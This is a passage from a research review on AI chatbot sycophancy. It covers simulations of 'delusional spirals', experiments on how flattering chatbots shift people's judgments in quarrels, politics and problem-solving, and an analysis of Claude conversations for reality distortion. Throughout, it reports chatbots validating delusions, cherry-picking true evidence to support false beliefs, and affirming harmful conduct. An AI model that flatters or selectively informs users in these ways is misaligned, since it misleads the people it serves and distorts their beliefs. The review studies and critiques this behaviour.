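Under these settings, a false belief can also sustain itself if π is high enough. Once the user is almost sure of the falsehood, she voices it nearly every time, and the bot's reports support it with probability π + (1 − π) × 2/5. When π is above one-sixth, that probability is more than half, and further conversation tends to deepen the false belief. When π is below one-sixth, the honest reports gradually correct her belief.

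Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, find a similar threshold with different mathematics. They track the logarithm of the user's odds, *H*, which is zero when she is undecided. In the simplest version of their model, *H* changes at the rate *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*. Here *a* combines how strongly the chatbot echoes her with how much she likes flattery, and *r* measures how readily she changes her mind unaided. If *a* is less than 2*r*, she drifts back towards being undecided. If it is greater, she settles into a firm belief, and a slight initial leaning can determine which side she takes. They did not estimate *a* or *r* from data on people, so their equation describes how a spiral could develop but not how often one does.

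### Truthful bots and informed users

Developers often try to make chatbots more reliable by having them retrieve and cite real sources. Chandra and colleagues tested an idealised version of this remedy, a bot that could report only true evidence but could choose which evidence to report. Spirals became less common but remained significantly more frequent than with an impartial bot, even at a sycophancy rate of 10%.

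A truthful bot can usually find something true that supports a false belief. With two items to choose from, it can do so unless both point towards the truth, so it succeeds in 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of rounds, compared with 40% if it chose at random. Limiting the bot to the truth still helps, because it raises the sycophancy rate at which a false belief sustains itself from one-sixth to about 42%. But if the bot had ten items, it could support the false belief more than 99% of the time, and the threshold would fall back to about 17%. The restriction may therefore achieve much less on a subject with a large and mixed literature than it did in the simulation.

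The other remedy was to tell the user how the bot chooses its reports, but not how often it is sycophantic. She begins by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then uses the bot's replies to estimate both the rate and whether vaccines are safe. This helped far more. PPC Land notes that the chart of results for informed users has a scale of only 1.5%, compared with 60% for users who trusted the bot. Informed users still spiralled significantly more often than the baseline at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50%. Beyond 60% the danger declined, because constant agreement is easy to detect. A user who detects it ends up about 50% sure that vaccines are safe, so she avoids the delusion but is no better informed than when she started.

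Chandra and colleagues present these results as evidence that even ideal reasoners are vulnerable. They are, but an informed user's vulnerability is necessarily small. Someone who starts at even odds and correctly understands how evidence reaches her will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99. When she is unsure of the bot's sycophancy rate, this limit applies to the average over all the rates she considers possible, so she can exceed it at some rates only if she falls below it at others. The much larger figures for trusting users result from agreement combined with a false assumption about the bot. Agreement alone does little harm to someone who knows exactly how it works, but few real users do.

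Even with both remedies in place, informed users spiralled more often than the baseline when the truthful bot's sycophancy rate was 20% or more. The truthful bot also misled these users more often than the bot that invented evidence. The researchers suggest that a wary user has fewer signs to detect when a bot selects among true facts.

*The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) extended the model by having the user talk afterwards to a friend who takes her at her word. When the bot was highly sycophantic, about 45% of trusting users became deluded and almost no informed users did. Yet informed users altered the friend's beliefs 85 to 95% as much as trusting users did. Konigsberg argues that this is because moderate errors arouse less suspicion than wild ones. But that cannot have produced the result, because the friend in the model is never suspicious of anyone.

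A simpler explanation is that the study measures how far the friend's final belief differs from what it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial bot. An informed user who has learned nothing has little to pass on, so her friend also misses the truth. Sycophancy has harmed the friend in this case, but without spreading a delusion.

### Certainty without discovery

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats agreement as a sampling problem and tests the idea on people. In its theory, a person forms a hypothesis from some initial data and tells it to a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would reply with examples drawn from the world, which would lead her to the truth over time if it was among the possibilities she was considering. A sycophantic chatbot instead gives her the examples she would expect to see if her hypothesis were true. If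 she takes them for independent evidence, she grows more certain of her hypothesis whether or not it is true.

They prove that the average belief across many such people doesn't change. In symbols, the expected value of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) equals *p*(*h* | *d*₀), where *h* is a hypothesis, *d*₀ the initial data and *d*₁ the chatbot's example. The proof assumes that people state each hypothesis as often as they believe it, so examples appear across the group as often as the group already expected.

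Individuals' beliefs do change, however. Imagine 100 people who each think hypothesis A is 60% likely and hypothesis B 40% likely. About 60 of them tell the chatbot A, hear examples that fit A, and end up nearly certain of it. The other 40 become nearly certain of B. Average confidence in A is still about 60%, so a survey that tracked only the average would show no effect. But if A is true, the average squared error of their beliefs has risen from 0.4² = 0.16 to about 0.40, because 40 people are now nearly certain of the wrong hypothesis.

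Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online for an experiment adapted from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. In each of three rounds, they stated a rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them a new sequence. The actual rule was that all three numbers were even.

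Many people who see 2-4-6 guess a narrower rule, such as "even numbers going up by two". A chatbot told to confirm that guess might show 8-10-12, while one told to challenge it might show 2-8-14. Both sequences obey the actual rule, so neither chatbot says anything false. The results for four of the five versions were as follows.

| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
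|---|---|---|
| Showed random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Showed sequences that broke the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Showed sequences that fitted the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Ran the game with no instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot in the last row had much the same effect as the one set up to confirm guesses. People who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule as people who used the ordinary chatbot. Most of the people who saw random sequences still didn't find it, but they learned that they didn't know the answer.

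The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. Chatbots that confirmed people's guesses and those that challenged them differed by about one standard deviation in their effect on confidence (*d* = 1.04), but the difference in discovery rates (8.4% against 14.1%) could easily be chance. The fivefold advantage of random sequences in discovery is statistically clear, though Batista and Griffiths had not listed that comparison among their main predictions. People who saw random sequences were also more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% for the confirming chatbot). If the most confused people left, the results overstate how much random sequences helped, although that could hardly explain the whole difference.

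Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so the results can't show whether the ordinary one left people worse off than they would have been alone. It is also unclear whether the ordinary chatbot's behaviour was sycophancy in the usual sense. Batista and Griffiths point out that a model may treat a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it. This would mislead the user just as much, but training the model to flatter less might not fix the problem.

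The fifth chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about which sequences to show, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. Heavy praise made the rule no harder to find than an ordinary chatbot's choice of examples did. The psychology news site PsyPost describes similar results from separate experiments, in which one-sided facts were the main reason sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable.

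### What users believe about the chatbot

The trusting user in these models never suspects that the chatbot is choosing evidence to suit her. Many real people seem close to this. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people used two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and the vast majority could not tell them apart. PsyPost reports that participants tended to consider sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. People are not wholly unaware of the problem, since many of those interviewed for *Invisible Saboteurs* could recall chatbots contradicting themselves to keep agreeing, but they can know that chatbots flatter without noticing when one is doing it.

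Warning people does not turn them into the informed user in the model either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their conduct as justified. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less (*d* = −0.18 for moral trust) and found it less objective. But the banner had no reliable effect on how far they thought they were in the right (*d* = −0.08) or on whether they meant to make amends. The study can't rule out a small benefit, because the margin of error for how far people thought they were in the right extends to about *d* = −0.19.

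The informed user in the simulation knows the exact procedure the bot uses to choose its reports, and she adjusts for it every time. Someone who has only seen a warning banner doesn't know how often the chatbot is sycophantic or which replies to discount. The simulation therefore shows the most that awareness could achieve, and the labels in this experiment achieved much less.

### Other sources and familiar arguments

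In Chandra's simulations, the user learns only from the bot. Real people also read, talk to friends and see doctors. Nora would need five independent unfavourable studies to undo the five the chatbot selected, but one conversation with a pharmacist might correct her about as well, if the pharmacist's opinion carried as much weight as those five studies together. In the tobacco model, policymakers who listened to more scientists were harder to deceive. Ghosh and colleagues also find that strong outside evidence can reverse an entrenched false belief, though this is harder when the chatbot cherry-picks true facts. The models are therefore most relevant to people who get most of their information on a subject from a chatbot, and to questions they discuss with nobody else.

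The simulations also treat every report as new information, but a chatbot may make the same argument in five different ways or repeat what the user has just told it. An ideal reasoner would count the repeated information only once. A person who counted it each time would do worse than the simulations predict.

Familiarity with the arguments for her own view can also work in the user's favour. The chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested brought people's choices closer together even though it gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. This couldn't have happened if people had given every argument equal weight and taken it at face value. A likely reason is that they had already thought of many of the supporting arguments, so they learned more from the opposing ones. A chatbot that leans towards the user but still raises the other side can therefore leave her better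 informed. None of the simulations accounts for some arguments being newer to the user than others.

### What simulated rates say about real ones

A figure such as "half of users spiral" depends on the simulation's settings and can't be read as an estimate for the public. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Playing games with knowledge*, adapted the simulation to test ways of interrupting spirals. They set the sycophancy rate at 90%, ran 50 rounds and counted a spiral when the user was more than 90% sure of the falsehood, which happened in 53.6% of cases. Their threshold is lower than Chandra's, and this matters considerably because a trusting user in Chandra's version would reach 90% with a lead of 6 misleading reports instead of 12. When they replaced the simulated bot with GPT-4o, configured to be highly sycophantic, every simulated user spiralled. Konigsberg's informed users almost never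 did. Published rates range from nearly zero to 100%, and all describe simulated users.

The sycophancy rate of real chatbots is hard to establish too. According to PPC Land, Chandra and colleagues took 50 to 70% as a rough guide, from earlier tests of leading models by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that those tests used medical and mathematical questions, and that models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed in only 14.7%. π stands for how often a chatbot picks its evidence to suit the user over a hundred rounds of ordinary conversation, which neither number measures.

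There is some direct evidence for the feedback loop, at least in conversations that had already gone badly wrong. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed real chat logs that contained delusions, and found that a statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the messages significantly better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user. Because the logs came only from such conversations, they can't be used to estimate how many others begin the same way but don't lead to delusions.

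## What do experiments show about sycophancy and human judgment?

Experiments on people seem to conflict. Chatbots instructed to flatter made people surer that they were in the right in a quarrel, and slightly more extreme in their political opinions. But an ordinary chatbot, which was also sycophantic, helped people answer questions more accurately than they did without one. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies compared their chatbots with different things.

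### How often chatbots side with the user

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and five colleagues found that the 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

The "49% more" figure is a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. Cheng and colleagues' preprint, an earlier version of the paper, gives the counts for 3,027 requests for personal advice. The human advisers, who were professional columnists and Reddit users whose comments had been popular, affirmed the person's conduct 39.1% of the time when they took a clear side. The models averaged about 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than double the human rate. If "49% more" had been a ratio, the models would have averaged only about 58%.

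Both rates leave out answers that took no clear side, which made up 57 to 86% of each model's answers and 68% of the human ones. Cheng and colleagues reasonably excluded them because human annotators could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. Across all answers, the models explicitly affirmed the user about 25% of the time and humans about 12%. The models still did so twice as often, but the gap shrinks to 13 points, and two of the 11 models no longer exceed the human rate.

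The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers judge whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had judged against the poster in every post selected, but the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

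The human rate in this test was 0% only because of how the researchers selected the posts. A new group of readers would probably have cleared some of the posters. The models also had to choose between two verdicts, so a coin toss would have cleared about half. They were no stricter when they could answer at length, clearing 56%. The test shows that the models often failed to tell people they were in the wrong, but not how much of that was flattery and how much was poor judgement.

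Finally, the models endorsed on average 47% of a set of statements about harmful conduct, such as lying about when documents were sent. The rates ranged from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are better evidence that sycophancy was widespread than of how sycophantic current chatbots are.

### Quarrels with other people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes from Reddit. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o's replies had supported the poster. In one dispute, a man had announced his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read either GPT-4o's reassuring reply or a version rewritten to say that the poster was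 in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed either to defend their conduct or to disapprove of it.

People who got the sycophantic replies felt more in the right, by 2.07 and 1.55 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.03 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.34, 1.04 and 0.49 points. For the live conversations, the margins of error imply effect sizes of about *d* = 0.6 for feeling in the right and *d* = 0.3 for willingness to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had got sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Neither the tone of the reply, warm or mechanical, nor whether participants thought a human had written it made a detectable difference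 to these judgements.

These results are strong evidence that a chatbot's verdict can change how people see a quarrel, but weaker evidence that sycophancy caused the change. In the live experiment, the comparison chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared people whom a chatbot had defended with people whom a chatbot had criticised, and it can't show how much either chatbot changed people's views. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

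It is also unclear who was right in the real quarrels, whereas the imagined disputes came with an outside verdict. The researchers chose situations in which either side might have a reasonable case, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. Some participants who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology, and some who became more willing may have accepted blame they didn't deserve.

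In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues describe a later experiment that used a neutral chatbot for comparison and found less harm. Among 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result. But it suggests that criticism from Cheng and colleagues' comparison chatbot may account for a good part of the difference they found.

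### Political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people that tested both ordinary chatbots and chatbots told to flatter. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version told to validate their views, some with one told to question those views, and some with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

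*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes a study in which a chatbot told to flatter people made their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. A version told to disagree made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The ordinary chatbot did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted it would. These are small changes after one short conversation, and the study can't show whether they would fade or build up.

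The third experiment separated the effects of flattery from those of information. One-sided facts accounted for most of the chatbots' influence on political views. When the chatbots offered no facts, people who talked to a flattering one ended up with views no more extreme than those of people who talked to a disagreeable one. A company could therefore remove every compliment from a chatbot's replies and leave most of its political effect in place.

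As the previous section mentioned, participants saw only the disagreeable chatbots as biased, although the researchers had instructed both kinds to take a side. This error probably makes sycophancy harder to resist. In one of Cheng and colleagues' imagined-dispute experiments, sycophantic replies affected people more if they thought the source was objective.

After talking to the flattering chatbots, participants were also more inclined to rate themselves as better than average in intelligence, empathy and other desirable traits. Unlike a mistaken view on gun control, an inflated self-image might affect how people treat advice on any subject. The effect may depend on the kind of conversation, because a longer study of personal advice did not find it.

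### Three weeks of personal advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran that longer study as the main experiment in their paper. They randomly assigned 1,364 people, from a sample chosen to resemble the US population, to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. The chatbot users discussed personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits every other day for three weeks. The neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, which makes it a fairer comparison than a chatbot that condemns the user.

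At the end of the experiment, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one (*d* = 0.20). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Nobody could recognise such a small effect in one person, which is why it fits the description of a diffuse harm.

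The researchers had planned to measure satisfaction, but only as an exploratory outcome, not as one of their main predictions. The figure also compares two chatbots, so it does not establish that people were less satisfied than they would have been without any chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral one did, but Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues suggest that these users had begun to judge their friends and family against a chatbot that understood them without effort. In support of this, the difference between how well people felt understood by other humans and by the chatbot was 0.56 points in the neutral group but only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. Similarly, in a shorter experiment with 592 people, participants who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot expected that a friend, partner or relative would need slightly more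 effort to understand them (*d* = 0.18).

The three-week trial found much less evidence of damage to judgement. Intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong, was almost identical in the sycophantic and neutral groups (*d* = 0.01). People in the sycophantic group were no more certain of their views than those in the neutral group, and did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person. They showed a slight tendency to rate themselves above specific people in their lives, but this could easily be chance.

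These results are reassuring about a few weeks of ordinary advice. They are weaker evidence about products that remember their users, because the researchers reset the chatbot after every conversation. Someone who brings up the same grievance each evening with a chatbot that recalls the previous evening's complaints could be affected differently.

### Solving problems and making decisions

It is easier to tell whether a chatbot has harmed someone's judgement when the question has a right answer. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (October 2025), Jessica Bo and colleagues asked 24 students to repair two machine-learning models, each with four planted errors, such as a failure to shuffle the data. Every student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one model and a less sycophantic one for the other. The chatbots behaved alike unless the student expressed a misconception, which the highly sycophantic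 one endorsed and the other corrected.

Students corrected fewer of their misconceptions and performed significantly worse when using the highly sycophantic chatbot. They relied on chatbots about equally often in both conditions, but they relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the other.

The sample was tiny, and the contrast between the chatbots was more extreme than people would meet in practice. The researchers gave a separate model the solutions so that it could identify each misconception, then passed its findings to both chatbots, so the less sycophantic one had help that an ordinary chatbot would lack. The study shows that a chatbot can do considerable damage by endorsing a beginner's mistakes. But no group worked alone, so it can't show whether the students would have done better without the sycophantic chatbot.

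Conlon and Schwardmann did include a condition without a chatbot. Each of their 1,500 participants faced ten of 30 tasks, which ranged from forecasting the stock market to dividing money with a stranger. The researchers took the tasks from an existing study of economic decisions rather than picking them to suit their hypothesis. For each task, participants were randomly assigned an ordinary chatbot, a version told to be more sycophantic, or no chatbot.

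The main measure was the gap between the choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions. With the ordinary chatbot, this gap narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations on average. If people leaning towards generosity gave a stranger $5 on average, people leaning the other way gave $2, and gifts had a standard deviation of $2, that reduction would narrow the gap from $3.00 to $2.56. The gap narrowed by a statistically detectable amount in ten of the 30 tasks and widened detectably in only one. The reduction was about as large in moral tasks as in others, and about as large in tasks with a right answer as in matters of preference.

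This result surprised most specialists. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in the social and computer sciences to predict it, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Only 10.0% expected it to bring them together by as much as it did. The survey counters the complaint that Conlon and Schwardmann chose tasks where nobody would have expected a problem, though it doesn't prove that the finding applies elsewhere.

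Sycophancy still reduced the benefit. The version that lost most of it was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't, about twice the ordinary chatbot's bias. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the ordinary chatbot's effect to the information it supplied. They looked for signs that people had thought for longer or reacted against the flattery, and found none.

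How much the chatbot improved decisions is less certain. In tasks with a right answer, it raised accuracy by a modest 0.12 standard deviations. It also raised people's confidence, by 0.14 standard deviations in those tasks and 0.12 in matters of preference. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that people found the advice informative. But in the number puzzle described in the previous section, confirming examples raised confidence without helping people find the rule. In the tasks with a right answer, accuracy rose too, so some of the extra confidence was deserved. Matters of preference have no right answer to check against, and closer agreement could also mean that the chatbot had steered everyone towards the same choice.

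The chatbot seems to have been typical. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 54 other models from eight companies and found that their chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average. Newer models were not steadily more sycophantic. People who used AI at least once a week converged more than other participants, so there was no sign that regular users were especially vulnerable.

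### Why the results differ

The table lists the main comparisons. An ordinary chatbot is one without special instructions to agree or disagree.

| Experiment | People | Chatbot tested | Compared with | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | 800 | Told to defend the user | Chatbot told to disapprove | Felt more in the right by 1.03 points out of 7 and were less willing to make amends by 0.49 |
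| Rathje and colleagues | 3,285 in three experiments | Told to validate the user | Chat about pets | Attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme |
| Rathje and colleagues | Part of the same sample | Ordinary | Chat about pets | No significant increase in extremity |
| Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, three-week trial | 1,364 | Told to affirm the user | Neutral chatbot | Lower social satisfaction (*d* = 0.20), no detectable change in humility |
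| *Invisible Saboteurs* | 24 | Built to endorse mistakes | Chatbot built to correct them | Worse performance |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,500 | Ordinary | No chat | Choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together, better accuracy |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Same sample | Told to be more sycophantic | No chat | No detectable change in how far apart choices were |

The measured effect of flattery depends heavily on the comparison group. Rathje and colleagues found that, compared with a chat about pets, a flattering chatbot made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and a disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. If they had compared only the flattering and disagreeable chatbots, the difference would have been 4.96 points, nearly twice the effect of flattery itself. Cheng and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in their live experiment and found a difference of 1.03 points.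 If that difference divided in the same way, flattery would account for a little over half of it, though nobody has measured this.

A company deciding how to train its next model needs to compare more and less sycophantic versions, and the evidence from such comparisons is fairly consistent against sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot helped less, the students in *Invisible Saboteurs* did worse, and the three-week trial found lower social satisfaction. For someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot at all, the relevant comparison is with no chatbot. Two studies compared an ordinary chatbot with no chat or an irrelevant chat. The ordinary chatbot did not make people more extreme on average, and in one of the studies it helped.

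The subject of the conversation probably matters as well. When someone asks about investing, a chatbot can supply facts they had not considered. When they ask about a quarrel, it usually has only their account, so it has less information to offset its bias. It can still raise the other person's point of view, but the sycophantic chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment did so in fewer than 10% of its replies. Conlon and Schwardmann's moral tasks had less of this problem, because deciding how much money to give a stranger involves no history with that person and no past behaviour to defend.

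The studies also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues recorded feelings and intentions, Rathje and colleagues recorded attitudes, and Conlon and Schwardmann recorded decisions, many of them with money at stake. A person can feel more justified after a conversation and still apologise the next day. The most useful missing experiment would compare an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot in real quarrels, and ask both parties a few weeks later what had happened.

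### Whether people prefer sycophancy

Several experiments suggest that users prefer sycophantic chatbots, which would give companies a commercial reason to supply them. In Cheng and colleagues' studies, participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the same source for similar questions. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that people had less trust in a chatbot that opposed their views than in other chatbots, even though it changed their opinions more.

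Most of these comparisons involve a chatbot that argues with the user or condemns them, and people can dislike that without wanting flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues offer better evidence because they included a neutral option. They had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then asked which one they would most like to continue talking to. Participants chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one more often mentioned objective advice.

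Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite. Their participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that is weaker. Participants had a stake in this last choice, because it could affect which chatbot they got for a later decision. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, students rated both chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, even though they performed worse with one of them.

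These findings can be reconciled if people like some agreement but not an unlimited amount. Conlon and Schwardmann made an ordinary, already sycophantic chatbot more sycophantic, while the other studies mostly started from a neutral or hostile one. If the ordinary level is close to what people like best, moving away from it in either direction would make a chatbot less popular. The purpose of the conversation may matter too. People with a personal problem may want to feel understood, while people working on an investment decision may find praise distracting.

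The April 2025 update gives reason to doubt that companies have already reached the level of sycophancy users like best. In OpenAI's A/B tests, people preferred HH and came back to it more often, even though the version it replaced was already sycophantic. Those tests tracked people's repeated use of a product they had chosen, so they are more relevant to commercial incentives than ratings from a single experiment. But HH also differed from other versions in its memory and training data, so flattery may not be the only reason for its popularity.

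## How often do chatbots validate delusions and distorted beliefs?

Chatbots seem to validate delusions in well under 1% of conversations, but nobody knows how many people this affects or how many of them would have become ill anyway. An experiment to find out would mean trying to make people delusional, which would be unethical, so researchers have instead searched chat logs and medical records and surveyed clinicians. Each method counts something different, so the percentages are easy to misread.

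### What Anthropic counted

In the largest search, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues examined a random sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people holding inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their own values. The first of these, which they call reality distortion, is the closest to a diffuse epistemic harm.

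A transcript rarely shows what the user believes afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured reality distortion *potential*, meaning that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs. They graded this potential by severity.

- **Mild:** the chatbot lets a small error pass, such as a mistaken statistic.
- **Moderate:** it validates a questionable belief or gives biased information.
- **Severe:** it confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user, or supplies fabricated information.

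Role-play did not count if the user knew it was fiction, but a chatbot's confident claims about what other people were thinking did, because it cannot know that. A conversation would rate as severe if the chatbot treated Nora's misdirected emails as proof that her colleagues were plotting against her.

To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine programming, which left 110,233. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each one for the three kinds of distortion and for four risk factors, including the user's vulnerability and emotional attachment to the chatbot. Where it found at least moderate potential for distortion, it also looked for signs that the distortion had actually occurred. Finally, it summarised the conversations, and software grouped similar summaries so that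 the researchers could study patterns without reading the chats themselves.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a distortion had taken hold appeared in 0.048%. This second figure includes only conversations in which the user explicitly committed to a false belief, with a statement like "I'm convinced now" rather than "that makes sense." Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of what they believed. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret.

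The 0.048% of conversations in which distortion took hold includes some with only moderate potential for it, and moderate cases were several times as common as severe ones. Dividing 0.048 by 0.076 therefore doesn't give the share of severe cases in which distortion took hold.

Claude rarely invented the false belief. Distortion most often came from sycophantic validation, followed by false precision, meaning exact answers to questions that nobody could answer exactly. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling, so much of the moderate-to-severe group probably consists of conversations about partners and relatives, with far fewer about secret plots. In most of these conversations, the distortion escalated as users sought validation, received it and built on it, much as in the simulated spirals.

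The rate varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with about 5% for healthcare and under 1% for software development. The 8% is not comparable with the 0.076%, because it includes moderate cases and covers more than false beliefs. For example, it could include someone who repeatedly asks Claude to write messages to a partner but believes nothing untrue. Software development made up about 40% of Claude's use, which lowers the overall average, so a chatbot that people use mainly for personal conversation could have a considerably higher rate.

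### How accurate the count is

To check Claude Opus 4.5's grading, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. The model matched 74% of these 350 ratings exactly and came within one grade on 96%. In a separate test, the initial screening wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential for distortion.

The researchers deliberately included many apparently severe conversations among the 50, since a random selection would probably have contained none. The test therefore gives fairly good evidence of whether the model can tell one grade from another, but little evidence of how often it raises false alarms in ordinary conversations. Even a tiny false-alarm rate matters when the harm is this rare. If the model wrongly graded one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. A test with 350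 ratings is far too small to rule out that error rate.

The evidence for the 0.048% figure is even weaker, because the researchers had only a handful of real examples to check the model against. They argue that if the model often raised false alarms, it would have produced many obvious ones while they were searching for those examples. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't give an error rate.

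Other problems would make the estimates too low. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not see a belief that grew over several weeks. People who act on a false belief also have no particular reason to come back and tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues think the 0.048% figure is probably a lower bound, but warn against treating any of their rates as precise. Severe cases are probably rare, nearer to one in 1,000 conversations than one in 100.

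### What 76,000 conversations would mean

Even a low rate can mean many affected conversations. At Claude's rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential.

The 76,000 figure counts daily conversations, not people, and someone in a delusional spiral may have several in a day and return the next. If each affected person had four a day, the figure would represent 19,000 people. If those same people returned every day for a month, the total would reach 2.28 million conversations, but if different people had them each day, far more people would be affected. The study did not follow users from one conversation to another, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

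The figure also isn't a count of confirmed harms, because a user may reject what the chatbot says and the severe grade includes fabricated information as well as delusions. The 0.048% rate would instead give 48,000 conversations a day in which users appeared to adopt or strengthen a false belief. Some of those users would have held the belief before the conversation, and many would never act on it.

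The calculation also applies a rate from Claude to a different chatbot. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary substantially between companies because the models behave differently and attract different users.

### Why approval is a poor warning

Sharma and colleagues also examined 563,612 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. For all three kinds of distortion, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for it.

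Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which a false belief had visibly taken hold. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not reflect their own values, which they often regretted. People seem to rate a conversation lower once they recognise that it misled them, so ratings tend to miss cases in which the user still believes the falsehood.

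The size of this effect is uncertain. People choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply. Timing may also explain part of the difference. Positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, while conversations with potential for distortion became more common. These conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall, and comparing them with the average for the whole period does not correct for this.

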